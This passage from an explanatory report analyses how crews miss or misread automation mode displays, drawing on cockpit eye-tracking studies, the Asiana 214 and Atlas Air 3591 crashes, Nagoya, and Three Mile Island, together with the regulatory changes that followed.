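Another approach is to move the mode information to where pilots already look. In *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, Li, White and colleagues (2016) placed the annunciator on the panel below the windscreen, close to the controls pilots use to select modes. Their 19 participants, who included professional pilots, private pilots and aerospace engineers, looked at the relocated labels for shorter periods and had smaller pupils, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of lower workload. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small.

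Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, kept the labels in place and drew a green border around the speed, altitude or heading figure affected by a mode change. The paper explains why the ordinary labels take effort to read. On a Boeing 777, a pilot who wants to know whether the automation is controlling the airspeed may have to go through the following steps:

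1. Read the autothrottle label.
2. Remember whether that mode controls speed, since the autothrottle can be engaged without doing so.
3. If it does not, read the pitch label, because the autopilot can also control speed by raising or lowering the nose.
4. Remember whether that pitch mode controls speed.
5. Check that the autopilot is actually engaged.

A green border around the speed would replace most of this work with a single look. Twenty participants with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying watched recordings of an approach to Gatwick in which the modes changed unexpectedly. With the borders, they looked at the display more often but for shorter periods, and rated the task less mentally demanding.

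These results are encouraging for better displays, but neither experiment shows that more pilots would correct a wrong mode. The experiments measured eye movements, pupil size and, for the borders, participants' own ratings of workload. The participants who watched recordings had no aircraft to fly or mode to correct. A border also might not have helped in the cruise event, because the 747's automation was controlling the altitude in both VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH, so the altitude would presumably have had the same border in either mode.

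A sound or vibration could do more than the annunciator to alert pilots whose eyes are on a checklist or the runway. Pilots would have to distinguish it from the many other signals in a cockpit, and they would still need to find out which mode had engaged and what it does. Such a cue would not fill the gap in knowledge that may explain the behavior of the nine pilots who saw VNAV ALT.

To address that gap, Boeing's researchers proposed reducing the number of modes from about 25 on a typical airliner to seven. The new labels would describe the aircraft's path, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so that pilots would no longer have to memorise a set of rules for each mode. The design was still a proposal when Rosenkrans wrote about it in 2008.

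### Looking, understanding and watching the aircraft

Eye trackers record where a pilot's eyes point, but the pilot's attention may be elsewhere. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which pilots let their minds wander while their eyes stayed on the instruments, and sometimes failed to make routine call-outs. A pilot can also be listening to a radio message while looking at a label. Conversely, a pilot can notice movement, such as a rapidly changing altitude, through peripheral vision without looking straight at it.

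The length of a look is also an uncertain guide to how much a pilot absorbed. Pilots in the small 777 study looked 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the readings they later remembered. The brief glances in the 747 simulator may therefore have been too short to take much in, but Sarter points out that they might equally mean the labels are easy to read. In NASA's earlier experiment, looks of more than eight seconds were rare and came when pilots seemed unsure what a label meant.

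For these reasons, Mumaw and Billman regard correct action as perhaps the best measure of awareness, backed up by what pilots say and by tests of what they know. By that standard, the cruise event is the strongest evidence in these studies, because the mode label was correct, there was a record of who looked at it, and an aware pilot would have taken a simple action. Its main weakness is that it tested 20 pilots on a single event, with an experimenter in place of a second pilot who might have spoken up.

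Pilots who seldom look at the annunciator may still keep track of the mode by watching what the aircraft does. In the 747 experiment, pilots clearly preferred speed, altitude and attitude readings to mode labels. Those readings have the advantage of showing the aircraft's actual behaviour, whatever mode it is supposed to be in. One pilot quoted by AeroSafety World (2010), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, described "treating the automation like a bad copilot" and watching everything the aircraft did during a mode change.

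This works when a wrong mode soon produces visibly wrong behaviour. But in the cruise event, the aircraft flew level in VNAV ALT just as it would have in VNAV PTH, so until the descent was due, the mode label was better evidence of what the aircraft would do next than its behaviour was.

Busy pilots can miss changes in what the aircraft is doing, just as they can miss mode labels. In two other scenarios, Dill and colleagues disconnected the autothrottle while crews were occupied with a holding pattern or a change of runway. The displays showed the disconnection, but the researchers had silenced the usual tone. The airspeed then began to fall, and this was visible on one of the instruments that pilots watch most. On two flights it dropped by more than 50 knots before either pilot reacted, and on one of those it had fallen by over 80 knots when the monitoring pilot said "watch your airspeed".

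## San Francisco, 2013, and Houston, 2019: modes the crew did not mean to enter

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, and its landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall in front of the runway. The crash destroyed the aircraft and killed three of the 307 people on board. The loss of airspeed was like those in NASA's simulator. The autothrottle had changed to a mode in which it did not control airspeed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed.

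In February 2019, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter dived into a bay near Houston. Thirty-two seconds earlier, a pilot had probably knocked a switch that activates a mode for abandoning a landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend but not order safety changes, investigated both accidents.

### How Asiana 214 lost its speed control

The pilot flying was a trainee captain gaining experience on the 777. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope signal was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent themselves. The NTSB set out what happened next in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014):

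1. The aircraft joined the final approach about 14 nautical miles from the runway, slightly above the normal three-degree path. Air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until they were five miles out. By that point they had let the aircraft get well above the path.
2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change speed mode, or FLCH SPD, in which the automation takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb.
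3. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This overrode the autothrottle without switching it off, and the autothrottle changed to HOLD mode.
4. He lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended faster with its engines at idle.
5. At 500 feet above the airport, the airspeed was falling rapidly and had just reached 137 knots, the correct approach speed. The aircraft was slightly above the path.
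6. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

The altitude on the panel was 3,000 feet, according to the aviation news outlet AIN in *Asiana 214*. One of the crew called for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing, 1.5 seconds before impact. By then the airspeed was 106 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. Lift varies with the square of airspeed, so a wing at 106 knots produces (106 ÷ 137)² ≈ 60% of its lift at 137 knots at the same angle to the air.

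At 500 feet the speed and height were both nearly right for a moment, and the Flight Safety Foundation's article on the accident called these readings deceptive. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute but needed only about 700 to stay on the path. In still air at 137 knots, 1,200 feet per minute is a slope of nearly five degrees. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by 500 feet, and the crew should have abandoned the landing there because of the descent rate and idle engines.

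### What HOLD meant

The annunciator correctly showed the autothrottle mode as "HOLD". In this mode, the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where they are and does not control airspeed.

HOLD makes sense in an ordinary descent. FLCH descends with the engines at idle, and once the levers have been at idle for two seconds, the autothrottle changes to HOLD, according to a trade magazine article published by Informa Markets. The autopilot then controls speed with the aircraft's pitch, as in the A320's OPEN DESCENT mode. At San Francisco, the pilot flying had disconnected the autopilot and was using pitch to get down to the runway. With the engines fixed at idle, he had to notice that the speed was too low and add power himself.

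The same label therefore had different implications depending on whether the autopilot was on. A pilot had to consider both "HOLD" and the state of the autopilot to work out that nothing automatic was controlling the speed. The word could suggest that the automation was holding the speed, but there is no evidence that anyone at San Francisco read it that way, since no one noticed the label.

The pilot flying did not understand how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together in flight level change (FLCH) mode, or what would happen when he overrode the autothrottle. He also misunderstood a feature that can engage the autothrottle automatically. All three pilots later told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the approach speed, but it would not do so while in HOLD during FLCH.

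Other 777 pilots shared this gap in knowledge. According to remarks by NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt, reported by FlightGlobal, investigators heard that the head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that pilots widely knew the autothrottle would not "wake up" in these circumstances. They also heard that an FAA test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, had not understood the feature. Informa Markets reported that some experienced 777 pilots did know about it and called it the "FLCH trap".

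These accounts don't establish how many pilots knew, but they make it doubtful that seeing "HOLD" would have been enough to warn this crew. A pilot who saw the label but believed the autothrottle would activate automatically when needed would have had no reason to add power.

### Why nobody corrected the mode

The pilot flying did not announce that he had selected FLCH. The crew had not consistently followed Asiana's procedures for making and calling out selections on the autopilot's control panel, and the NTSB thought this was probably why he said nothing.

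The pilot monitoring was probably occupied with the flaps. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides for the board's meeting on the accident, he delayed setting the flaps to their next position until just after the other pilot selected FLCH. AIN reported that he had been waiting for the aircraft to slow to the right speed for that setting.

The crew then failed to monitor the airspeed, which would have revealed the problem whatever mode was active. Investigators attributed this to the crew's expectations, a heavier workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use all available automation and gave them little manual flying in normal operations. The investigators thought more manual flying would probably have helped the pilot flying to recognise the falling speed and add power.

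The NTSB's statement of probable cause goes well beyond a missed label, listing the mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The board concluded that this had made a mode error more likely.

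### What would have helped earliest at San Francisco

If the pilot flying had called out "flight level change" when he selected FLCH, the instructor could have caught the mistake and pointed out that the aircraft would climb because the panel was set to 3,000 feet. But the pilot flying noticed the climb himself moments later, and he lost automatic speed control because he stopped the climb by pulling back the thrust levers. To prevent that, the instructor would also have had to know what pulling back the levers would do, but he too had expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed.

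A clearer label could have helped only after HOLD was active. If one of the pilots had looked at wording such as "NO SPEED CONTROL", he would have learned what the crew did not know, that the autothrottle was not controlling airspeed.

A guarded switch would have done little, because the pilot flying meant to press the FLCH button, and he put the autothrottle in HOLD by moving the thrust levers, which pilots must always be free to do. A prompt when he selected FLCH might have worked better if it had warned him that the aircraft was about to climb. He wanted to descend, so he would have had good reason to cancel it.

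Different mode logic could have protected the aircraft without anyone having to notice or understand the mode. The 777 could already control its speed in this situation, depending on how the pilots had set the switches for their flight directors, which provide steering guidance. Asiana's informal practice on a visual approach was to turn both flight directors off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. The crew followed this loosely, so the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and maintained 137 knots, according to the NTSB.

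A switch for steering guidance determined whether the engines would keep the aircraft at a safe speed. A pilot turning off steering guidance has no obvious reason to think about the autothrottle. A simpler design could restore speed control whenever the airspeed falls too low, whether the flight directors are on or off.

Such logic can also be dangerous, because pilots sometimes need the autothrottle not to intervene, as in the aborted takeoff that Sarter and Woods described to 737 pilots. A designer would have to decide when low speed justifies overriding the pilot.

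A low-speed warning would have come later than any of these measures, but it would have worked even if the crew did not know which mode was active. The 777 had such a warning, but it was designed mainly to prevent a stall in cruise. The NTSB suggested that an alert for approaches might need to account for airspeed, altitude and the time the engines need to respond. An aircraft close to the ground with idle engines needs an earlier warning than one at cruising altitude.

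According to its letter to Asiana, the NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the FAA, two to Boeing and four to Asiana. The board wanted both a simpler automation design and better training in how the system works, since either could reduce errors of this kind. It also called for adherence to call-outs, guidance on using flight directors during visual approaches, more manual flying and the improved low-speed alert.

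### Houston: 32 seconds in go-around mode

Atlas Air flight 3591 was carrying cargo from Miami to Houston on 23 February 2019. The first officer was flying, and the captain was monitoring. They had set 3,000 feet on the control panel and selected flight level change. The Asiana pilot had selected the same type of mode with the same altitude set. The 767 was above 3,000 feet, so it descended as they intended.

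The aircraft entered go-around mode about 40 miles from the airport, at 6,300 feet. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing, and it adds thrust and raises the nose to start a climb. Neither pilot announced the change, and a crew would have had no reason to choose that mode there. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020) uses the flight recorders to trace what followed.

| Seconds after the mode engaged | What happened |
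|---|---|
| 0 | The cockpit recorder picked up a click |
| 0–6 | The thrust levers moved forward, and the nose rose from 1 degree below the horizon to 4 degrees above it |
| 5 | A pilot, probably the first officer, retracted the speedbrakes |
| About 6 | The first officer probably began pushing the control column forward |
| 13–14 | The first officer said "oh" and then "whoa" |
| 15 | The captain began pulling back on his own column |
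| 17–20 | The first officer said twice that the aircraft was stalling, which it was not |
| 25 | The captain asked "what's goin' on?" as the aircraft descended through about 3,000 feet |
| 28 | A pilot riding in the cockpit's spare seat shouted "pull up" |
| 32 | The recording ended as the aircraft hit the marsh |

The nose had dropped to about 49 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft covered the last 3,000 feet in about seven seconds. All three people on board died.

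The annunciator showed the mode change at the top of each pilot's attitude display. Before the change, the labels were "THR HLD" (the thrust levers were holding their position), "SPD" (the aircraft's pitch was controlling speed), "HDG SEL" (the autopilot was following a selected heading) and "CMD" (the autopilot was on). Afterwards, "GA" replaced each of the first three labels, and a box appeared temporarily around each new one. "GA" also appeared on the engine display.

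Under Atlas's procedures, pilots were to disconnect the automation if it did something unwanted. Neither pilot disconnected it or mentioned the mode, which remained active for the rest of the flight. The NTSB concluded that neither knew the mode had changed.

### Why the change was easy to miss

For about the first ten seconds, the captain was busy setting up the approach and talking to air traffic control, and he was probably looking down at the flight management computer.

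The aircraft's behaviour was also similar to what both pilots expected. At 3,000 feet, the automation would have added thrust and raised the nose slightly to level off, and the pilot flying would have retracted the speedbrakes. The go-around mode also added thrust and raised the nose, but 3,300 feet too early. The first officer seems to have retracted the speedbrakes instinctively when he heard and felt the change. To notice the error, the pilots needed to compare the altitude or the mode labels with what they expected.

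Investigators could not determine where either pilot was looking. The NTSB had long recommended cockpit cameras, partly for this reason. The FAA said in 2018 that it would not require cameras, but it considered requiring recorders that store more data on switches and displays. Those recorders could show what a mode label read, but not whether anyone looked at it.

### The mode, the illusion and the pilot

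The mode change alone did not put the aircraft in danger. The automation was commanding a climb from 6,300 feet, and the crew could have disconnected it and resumed their descent. NASA's database of voluntary safety reports contained 11 cases of accidental go-around activation on other aircraft models between 1990 and 2017, and every crew regained control. Some strayed from their assigned altitudes, and one 747 crew recovered only after the stall warning activated. Voluntary reports overrepresent good outcomes because crews killed in crashes cannot file them.

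At Houston, the first officer pushed the aircraft into a dive, probably because of an illusion. The inner ear cannot distinguish forward acceleration from a backward tilt of the head. In cloud, with no horizon to look at, a pilot in an accelerating aircraft can feel the nose rising when it is not. Pilots and doctors call this a somatogravic illusion. If *a* is the forward acceleration and *n* the vertical load, both as multiples of gravity, a simple estimate of the apparent nose-up angle is

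apparent angle = arctan(*a* ÷ *n*).

The recorded acceleration peaked at 0.27 g. With a normal vertical load of 1 g, this gives an apparent angle of about 15 degrees. Pushing the nose down reduces the vertical load, and at 0.5 g the angle would be about 28 degrees. The first officer's attempt to correct the sensation could therefore have made it stronger.

Knowing that the go-around mode was active might have explained the acceleration to the first officer, but it would not have removed the illusion, which can occur whether or not the pilot chose to accelerate. The NTSB listed seven earlier airline crashes in which pilots had experienced it, which killed 529 people in total. Pilots protect against the illusion by trusting the attitude display, which shows the aircraft's true pitch. The investigators found no evidence that the first officer's pitch information was faulty, yet he kept pushing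 the nose down.

The first officer's poor proficiency made matters worse. He had failed to complete initial training at two airlines, did not tell Atlas about either failure, and had tried unsuccessfully to become a captain at another airline. Instructors said that unexpected events overwhelmed him and that he acted without thinking. The captain also responded badly, pulling against the first officer for about ten seconds without announcing that he was taking control, and each pilot moved the elevator on his own side.

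The probable cause was the first officer's inappropriate response to the accidental mode change. The captain's poor monitoring and failure to take control contributed. The accident is good evidence that a busy crew can miss a correct mode display. It is weaker evidence that a more noticeable label would have prevented the crash, because the first officer's error persisted despite the much larger attitude display.

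### Nagoya: a mode the crew knew about

At Nagoya in 1994, by contrast, the crew spoke about the go-around mode but could not get the aircraft out of it. The first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 had accidentally activated the mode during the approach. According to the NTSB, the crew tried to continue the approach by moving the controls by hand while the autopilot was still engaged. When they finally disengaged it, the aircraft was so far out of trim that it pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. In 1989, the captain of another A300 had made the same mistake while approaching Helsinki, but that crew immediately retrimmed the aircraft and recovered. A clearer label would have helped little at Nagoya, but mode logic that disengaged the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard against it would have done so sooner than the crew did.

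The Houston 767 had a similar weakness, because pushing or pulling the control column with more than 25 pounds of force overrode the autopilot without disconnecting it. A pilot at San Francisco also overrode the autothrottle by hand and left it engaged in a mode he did not understand. Disconnecting automation whenever a pilot pushes against it might avoid such conflicts, but a pilot who bumped the controls could then disconnect it by accident.

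### A switch within reach of the wrist

The earliest opportunity to prevent the Houston accident was at the go-around switch. The 767 has one on the underside of each thrust lever, where a pilot holding the levers can press it with a thumb. The speedbrake lever is just to the left. Under Atlas's procedures, the pilot flying was to keep a hand on that lever while the speedbrakes were out, as a reminder to retract them. This could put the left wrist of a pilot in the right-hand seat under the thrust levers, close to the switch.

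The aircraft had just flown into light turbulence, and the NTSB concluded that this had probably moved the first officer's arm so that his wrist or watch touched the switch. The investigators confirmed in a simulator how close a pilot's wrist could come to the switch, but they assumed that the first officer was following the procedure and did not know whether he was wearing a watch.

The aircraft did restrict entry to go-around mode. The switches work only once the crew has extended the flaps or slats, or once the autopilot is following a glideslope signal, according to the FAA's *Boeing Model 757 and 767 Airplane Inadvertent Pilot Activation of Go-Around Mode*. The Houston crew had extended the slats to slow down, which armed the mode while the aircraft was still 40 miles from the airport.

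A stricter condition could also depend on altitude or distance from the runway, since no crew would have wanted to abandon a landing from where the 767 was. It would not prevent accidental activation close to the ground, which happened to an airliner at 120 feet at Kajaani, Finland, in 1994. That crew landed too fast, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

Designers could also fit a guard or move the switch. Pilots near the ground need to start a go-around immediately, so having to lift a guard first would be a serious drawback. Moving the switch a few centimetres away from the hand on the speedbrake lever might be safer, although pilots would have to learn the new position. Requiring a slightly longer press might stop a knock in turbulence from triggering the switch, but it would delay the go-around slightly, and designers would need to test it.

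A required call-out would not have helped as early, because nobody on the Houston flight knew there was a selection to announce. A rule that pilots call out every change on the annunciator would have helped only if one of them had looked at it, and airline pilots in simulators often did not.

A spoken alert such as "go-around" could have reached both pilots without either looking at the display. The first officer began to push after about six seconds. In a simulator study cited by the NTSB, pilots took between 1.9 and 18.2 seconds to respond to an unexpected event, with an average of 8.4. An average response at Houston would therefore have come too late to stop the first push, but early enough for the captain to take control. It is impossible to know whether the first officer would have believed the alert over what he felt.

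### What regulators did after Houston

The NTSB did not recommend moving or redesigning the switch. It found no other report of accidental go-around activation on a 767 and thought such events might be rare, or that crews might easily correct them and not report them. It asked the FAA to warn pilots about the switch and the speedbrake lever. Four of its other five new recommendations concerned pilots' records and selection.

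The remaining recommendation was for the FAA to study automatic ground collision avoidance, a military system that steers an aircraft away from the ground if the pilot does not. By June 2018, the system had been credited with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots. It could protect a disoriented crew who had not identified the active mode, but engineers would have to adapt it for airliners, which are less manoeuvrable than fighters.

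The FAA issued the requested warning in October 2021, 15 months after the NTSB adopted its report. The FAA added that a captain reaching across to the flap lever could hit the other go-around switch. It advised pilots, airlines and trainers to be aware of the accident, and suggested that careful cross-checking of instruments could stop such events from escalating. Cross-checking relies on the same displays that the Houston crew had missed.

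The Spokesman-Review reported that Boeing declined to comment on the alert. A trade magazine article from Informa Markets questioned whether the design was at fault, because an accidental press was so unlikely to cause a crash. That low probability is a reasonable objection to an expensive redesign, but the NTSB could not establish from its search how often pilots press the switch by accident without reporting it.

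The FAA had worked on the wider problem for years. Its 1996 study of cockpit automation discussed Nagoya and Helsinki, and a 2013 study with industry recommended simpler, more intuitive modes and better feedback when modes change. The FAA also introduced a certification rule that requires controls and displays to give crews feedback on their actions and help them detect their errors. Such rules mainly affect new designs, and the 767 at Houston dated from 1992.

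In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, went further than the formal recommendations. He wrote that mode changes should be clear and unambiguous, and suggested that simple software changes might improve crews' awareness even on the 767. Two of the other four board members joined his statement.

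## Three Mile Island, 1979: a light that showed the command and lights that went unseen

The mode labels at San Francisco and Houston were correct, but the pilots missed them. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania also missed correct lights, and they trusted another light that misled them. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the plant's second reactor stuck open. The operators believed it had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. About half of the reactor's core melted, although the building around it held in most of the radioactive material.

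The operators were wrong about which valves were open, not about which mode a machine was in, so these were not mode errors. The accident is still relevant to mode displays, because a mode label can also show a command instead of its result, or be correct and go unseen. A mode can also stay active after the task that required it is over, as vertical speed mode probably did at Strasbourg.

### The relief valve and its light

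The reactor heated water to about 600°F and kept it under high pressure so that it would not boil. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, regulated that pressure. A pilot-operated relief valve on top of the tank let out steam if the pressure rose too far.

To open the valve, the control system sent current to a solenoid, a coil that acts as a magnet. The solenoid opened a small pilot valve, and steam pressure then opened the main valve. When the pressure fell, the control system cut the current and the main valve was supposed to close. If it stuck open, operators could stop the leak from the control room by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe.

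The light in the control room was on when the solenoid had power and off when it did not. It was therefore off whether the valve had closed or had stuck open after receiving the command to close.

In October 1979, the President's Commission on the accident reported that the plant had added this light because the relief valve had stuck open in 1978. The light gave operators more information about the command, but it could not show whether the valve had stuck open again.

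### Two hours and 22 minutes

The accident began at about 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The generators carried heat away from the reactor by boiling this water, which was separate from the reactor's own. Once the supply stopped, the reactor's water began to heat up and its pressure rose.

| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opened, as designed |
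| 8 seconds | The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel continued to give off heat |
| 13 seconds | The control system cut power to the solenoid and the light went out, but the valve stuck open |
| 14 seconds | An operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps began injecting water into the reactor system |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stopped one injection pump and reduced the flow from another |
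| 8 minutes | An operator found two emergency feedwater valves closed and opened them |
| 11 minutes | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building |
| 15 minutes | A safety disc burst on the tank that collected the relief valve's discharge |
| 73 and 100 minutes | Operators turned off the main reactor coolant pumps in two stages |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators closed the block valve |

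In the first 100 minutes, the reactor system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity. That is an average of about 320 gallons a minute, although some of the water left through another pipe.

The operators had several clues that the relief valve was open, including the temperature of its drain pipe. An emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe had often been hot before the accident because a valve was leaking slightly. The shift supervisor also expected it to be hot for a while because the relief valve had just opened. Because the light was out, leftover heat was a reasonable explanation at first, but became less convincing the longer the temperature stayed high.

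The water in the sump and the burst disc were stronger evidence of a leak, but neither pointed to the relief valve as directly as a position light would have. Some of the instruments for the collecting tank were behind the main control panel. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

Besides the light, the most misleading reading was the water level in the pressuriser, which was rising. The operators had learned to avoid filling the tank completely, because a full tank would make the pressure hard to control. They took the high level to mean that the reactor system had plenty of water, and reduced the emergency injection.

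The pressure had fallen so far that water in the reactor system had reached saturation, the point at which water boils at a given pressure. The resulting steam was pushing water into the pressuriser while the system as a whole was losing it. According to the President's Commission, Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, believed saturation had also occurred in an incident a year earlier but had not emphasised the danger to its operators. When it happened again, the operators did not recognise what it meant.

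The gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressuriser, but the operators needed to know how much water covered the core, and the control room had no instrument for that. Even an accurate display can mislead people who use it to judge something it does not measure.

Accounts differ on why the operators finally closed the block valve. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Closing it earlier would have been a useful test, because a recovery in pressure would have shown that the relief valve was leaking, whatever its light indicated. By the time they closed it, part of the core was already above the water.

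A light that showed the valve's true position would probably have helped this crew a lot. They had relied on the existing light, they knew what an open relief valve was, and they could shut off the leak with one switch. By contrast, some of the 747 pilots who saw VNAV ALT may not have known what it implied. The President's Commission was more cautious. It said that the light had contributed to the confusion, but listed it as one of several problems, including the operators' poor grasp of saturation, and said that timely attention to these problems would probably have prevented the accident.

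### The valves nobody noticed

When the main feedwater pumps stopped, the emergency pumps started as designed, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines kept water from reaching the steam generators. The operator who saw the pumps running assumed that the water was getting through.

Both valves had a position light in the control room, and both lights correctly showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light. The President's Commission could not explain why the operators had missed the other.

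Eight minutes into the accident, somebody realised that the steam generators were getting no water. An operator first checked a different pair of valves, which open once the pumps reach full speed, and found them open. He then looked at the lights for the two closed valves, understood them without difficulty and opened the valves.

Removing the tag would have exposed only a second light like the one the operators had already missed. They also had little reason to check these valves, which were supposed to stay open except during one test. A position light shows "closed" whether someone has closed the valve for a test or forgotten to reopen it, so an operator must also know that the valve should be open to recognize a problem. An alarm that sounded when the emergency pumps started against a closed valve would have alerted them to the mismatch, although other alarms would have competed for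 their attention.

The delay distracted the operators while they were trying to work out what was wrong, but it contributed little to the core damage, because the reactor was losing water through the relief valve anyway. The closed valves are still good evidence that a crew can overlook a correct display.

### How the valves came to be closed

Plant staff had closed both valves on 26 March, two days before the accident, for a routine test of the emergency pumps. The President's Commission did not establish why the valves were closed during the accident, but considered three explanations most likely:

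- nobody had reopened them after the test
- staff had reopened them, but operators closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident
- someone had closed them by mistake after the test, from controls elsewhere in the plant

These explanations differ greatly in how long the lights went unnoticed. If nobody reopened the valves after the test, they had been closed for at least 28 hours when the accident began. With eight-hour shifts, at least three new crews would have taken over a panel that correctly showed both valves closed. If the operators closed them by mistake during the accident, the lights had shown them closed for eight minutes at most.

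The test procedure was unsafe even if staff reopened the valves afterwards. A 1978 revision had them close both valves at once, which the plant's operating licence did not allow. The utility approved the revision without anyone noticing the conflict. If staff had tested one line at a time, the other could still have supplied water, and a single forgotten valve could have blocked only one line.

The utility also had no systematic check of valve positions when shifts changed, so a new crew could inherit a mistake that no one was responsible for looking for. Better lights might have made the mistake easier to find, but a required check would have given someone a reason to look for it.

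The relief valve and the feedwater valves therefore give different answers to the questions that matter for a mode display:

| Question | Relief valve | Emergency feedwater valves |
|---|---|---|
| Was the display correct? | It was correct about the command but not about the valve | Yes |
| Did the operators look at it? | Yes | Not for about eight minutes |
| Did they understand it? | They took it to show the valve's position | Yes, once one of them looked |
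| How did the equipment get into that state? | It opened automatically as designed, then failed to close | Investigators never established this, but staff may have left the valves closed after a test |

Operators needed a true indication of the relief valve's position, or equipment that closed the block valve when the pressure kept falling. Requiring confirmation before the relief valve opened would not have addressed the fault, because the valve was supposed to open and might still have stuck. For the feedwater valves, a control on the test could have prevented the problem without relying on anyone to notice a light. The valves were closed deliberately for the test, so the control would have needed to cover the end of the test as well as the beginning.

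### Showing the valve instead of the command

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up an action plan of changes for existing and future plants. One item, described in *Task II.D*, called for every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to show the position of these relief and safety valves in the control room.

The agency's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980) required plants to detect the valve's position directly or reliably measure the flow in its discharge pipe. Either method would have revealed the leak at Three Mile Island, because both depend on whether the valve is open, not on the current to its solenoid. The agency also wanted an alarm, so that operators would not have to be looking at the light to know that a valve had opened.

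The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task I.D* notes that the new rules also required the industry to develop and install systems to detect the liquid level in pressurised reactors. Operators would then no longer have to infer the level from the pressuriser.

### Reviewing the control rooms

Every commercial nuclear plant operating or under construction in the United States also had to have its control-room design reviewed in detail. The reviewers used the regulator's guidelines or an acceptable substitute, such as a survey programme written by owners of boiling water reactors. These reviews could deal with problems like instruments in hard-to-see places, but they came before most of the on-screen controls that later led to new kinds of errors.

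Plants also had to install a safety parameter display, a console that brings together the main readings operators need in an emergency. The regulator considered it so useful that it told plants not to delay it while they completed other improvements. But when the regulator's staff evaluated the displays at 57 reactors, a large percentage of the designs did not meet the requirements. In 1989 the agency sent plants a report describing acceptable designs and the features its staff had rejected.

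### A display that existing plants did not have to install

Another proposal, closer to the problem with the feedwater valves, was for a display that would show operators when a safety system was bypassed or unable to work, for instance because someone had left a valve in the wrong position after maintenance or a test. Plants still awaiting a licence had already committed to such a display, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered whether 71 others should add one.

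Its analysts estimated the cost at $644,500 per plant, of which only $10,000 was for alarms and indicators in the control room. Most of the rest was for bringing signals from the equipment through the plant, including 30 miles of cable, and for the labour to design and install the system. A light wired only to a command avoids much of this work.

The analysts assumed that the new display would reduce operator error by an average of about 2%. They expected a modest but significant improvement at some plants and no discernible effect at others. From this they calculated how much less often a core would melt at two representative reactors:

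- pressurised water reactors: 47 plants × 28 years × 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year ≈ 0.00114
- boiling water reactors: 24 plants × 25 years × 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year ≈ 0.00023

Together, these amount to about 0.0014 fewer core melts over the remaining lives of all 71 plants, or roughly one chance in 700 of preventing a single melt. The total cost was $48.6 million. The analysts also estimated that the changes would avoid 12,000 person-rem, a measure of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed, at about $4,000 per person-rem.

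The calculation depends heavily on the 2%, which was assumed, not measured in operators using the display. The analysts warned that the real improvement could vary widely. They gave the proposal medium priority, and the agency eventually closed the matter without imposing new requirements. This decision is weak evidence about whether such displays work, but it shows that the agency was unwilling to require one everywhere based on a plausible benefit.

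### A second person checks the valves

The *Clarification* also required plants to improve how they verified that staff had done operating tasks correctly. This included independent verification, in which someone other than the person who did the work checks it. After a pump test, for instance, a second qualified person would confirm that the valves were back in their required positions. Under separate rules, plants also check equipment before changing the whole reactor's operating mode.

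Independent verification addresses two weaknesses of the feedwater lights by having someone check a particular valve at a particular time and telling that person what position it should be in. A check at the end of the test on 26 March could have caught valves that nobody had reopened, but catching valves that someone closed afterwards would have taken a later check or continuous monitoring.

The second check is also less reliable when it isn't independent of the first. If the checker watches a colleague turn a switch and signs the form, both may accept the command as proof that the valve moved. Two people using the same faulty procedure may also both approve an unsafe arrangement. Under the 1978 revision, a checker could have confirmed that staff had correctly closed both emergency feedwater valves, even though the licence prohibited closing both at once.

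The regulator's *Clarification* said that automatic monitoring of equipment could reduce human verification but would not always remove the need for it. At the existing plants that never had to install the wider monitoring system, the second person still did more of this checking.

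## Digital nuclear control rooms: experiments on mode errors and on showing what automation does

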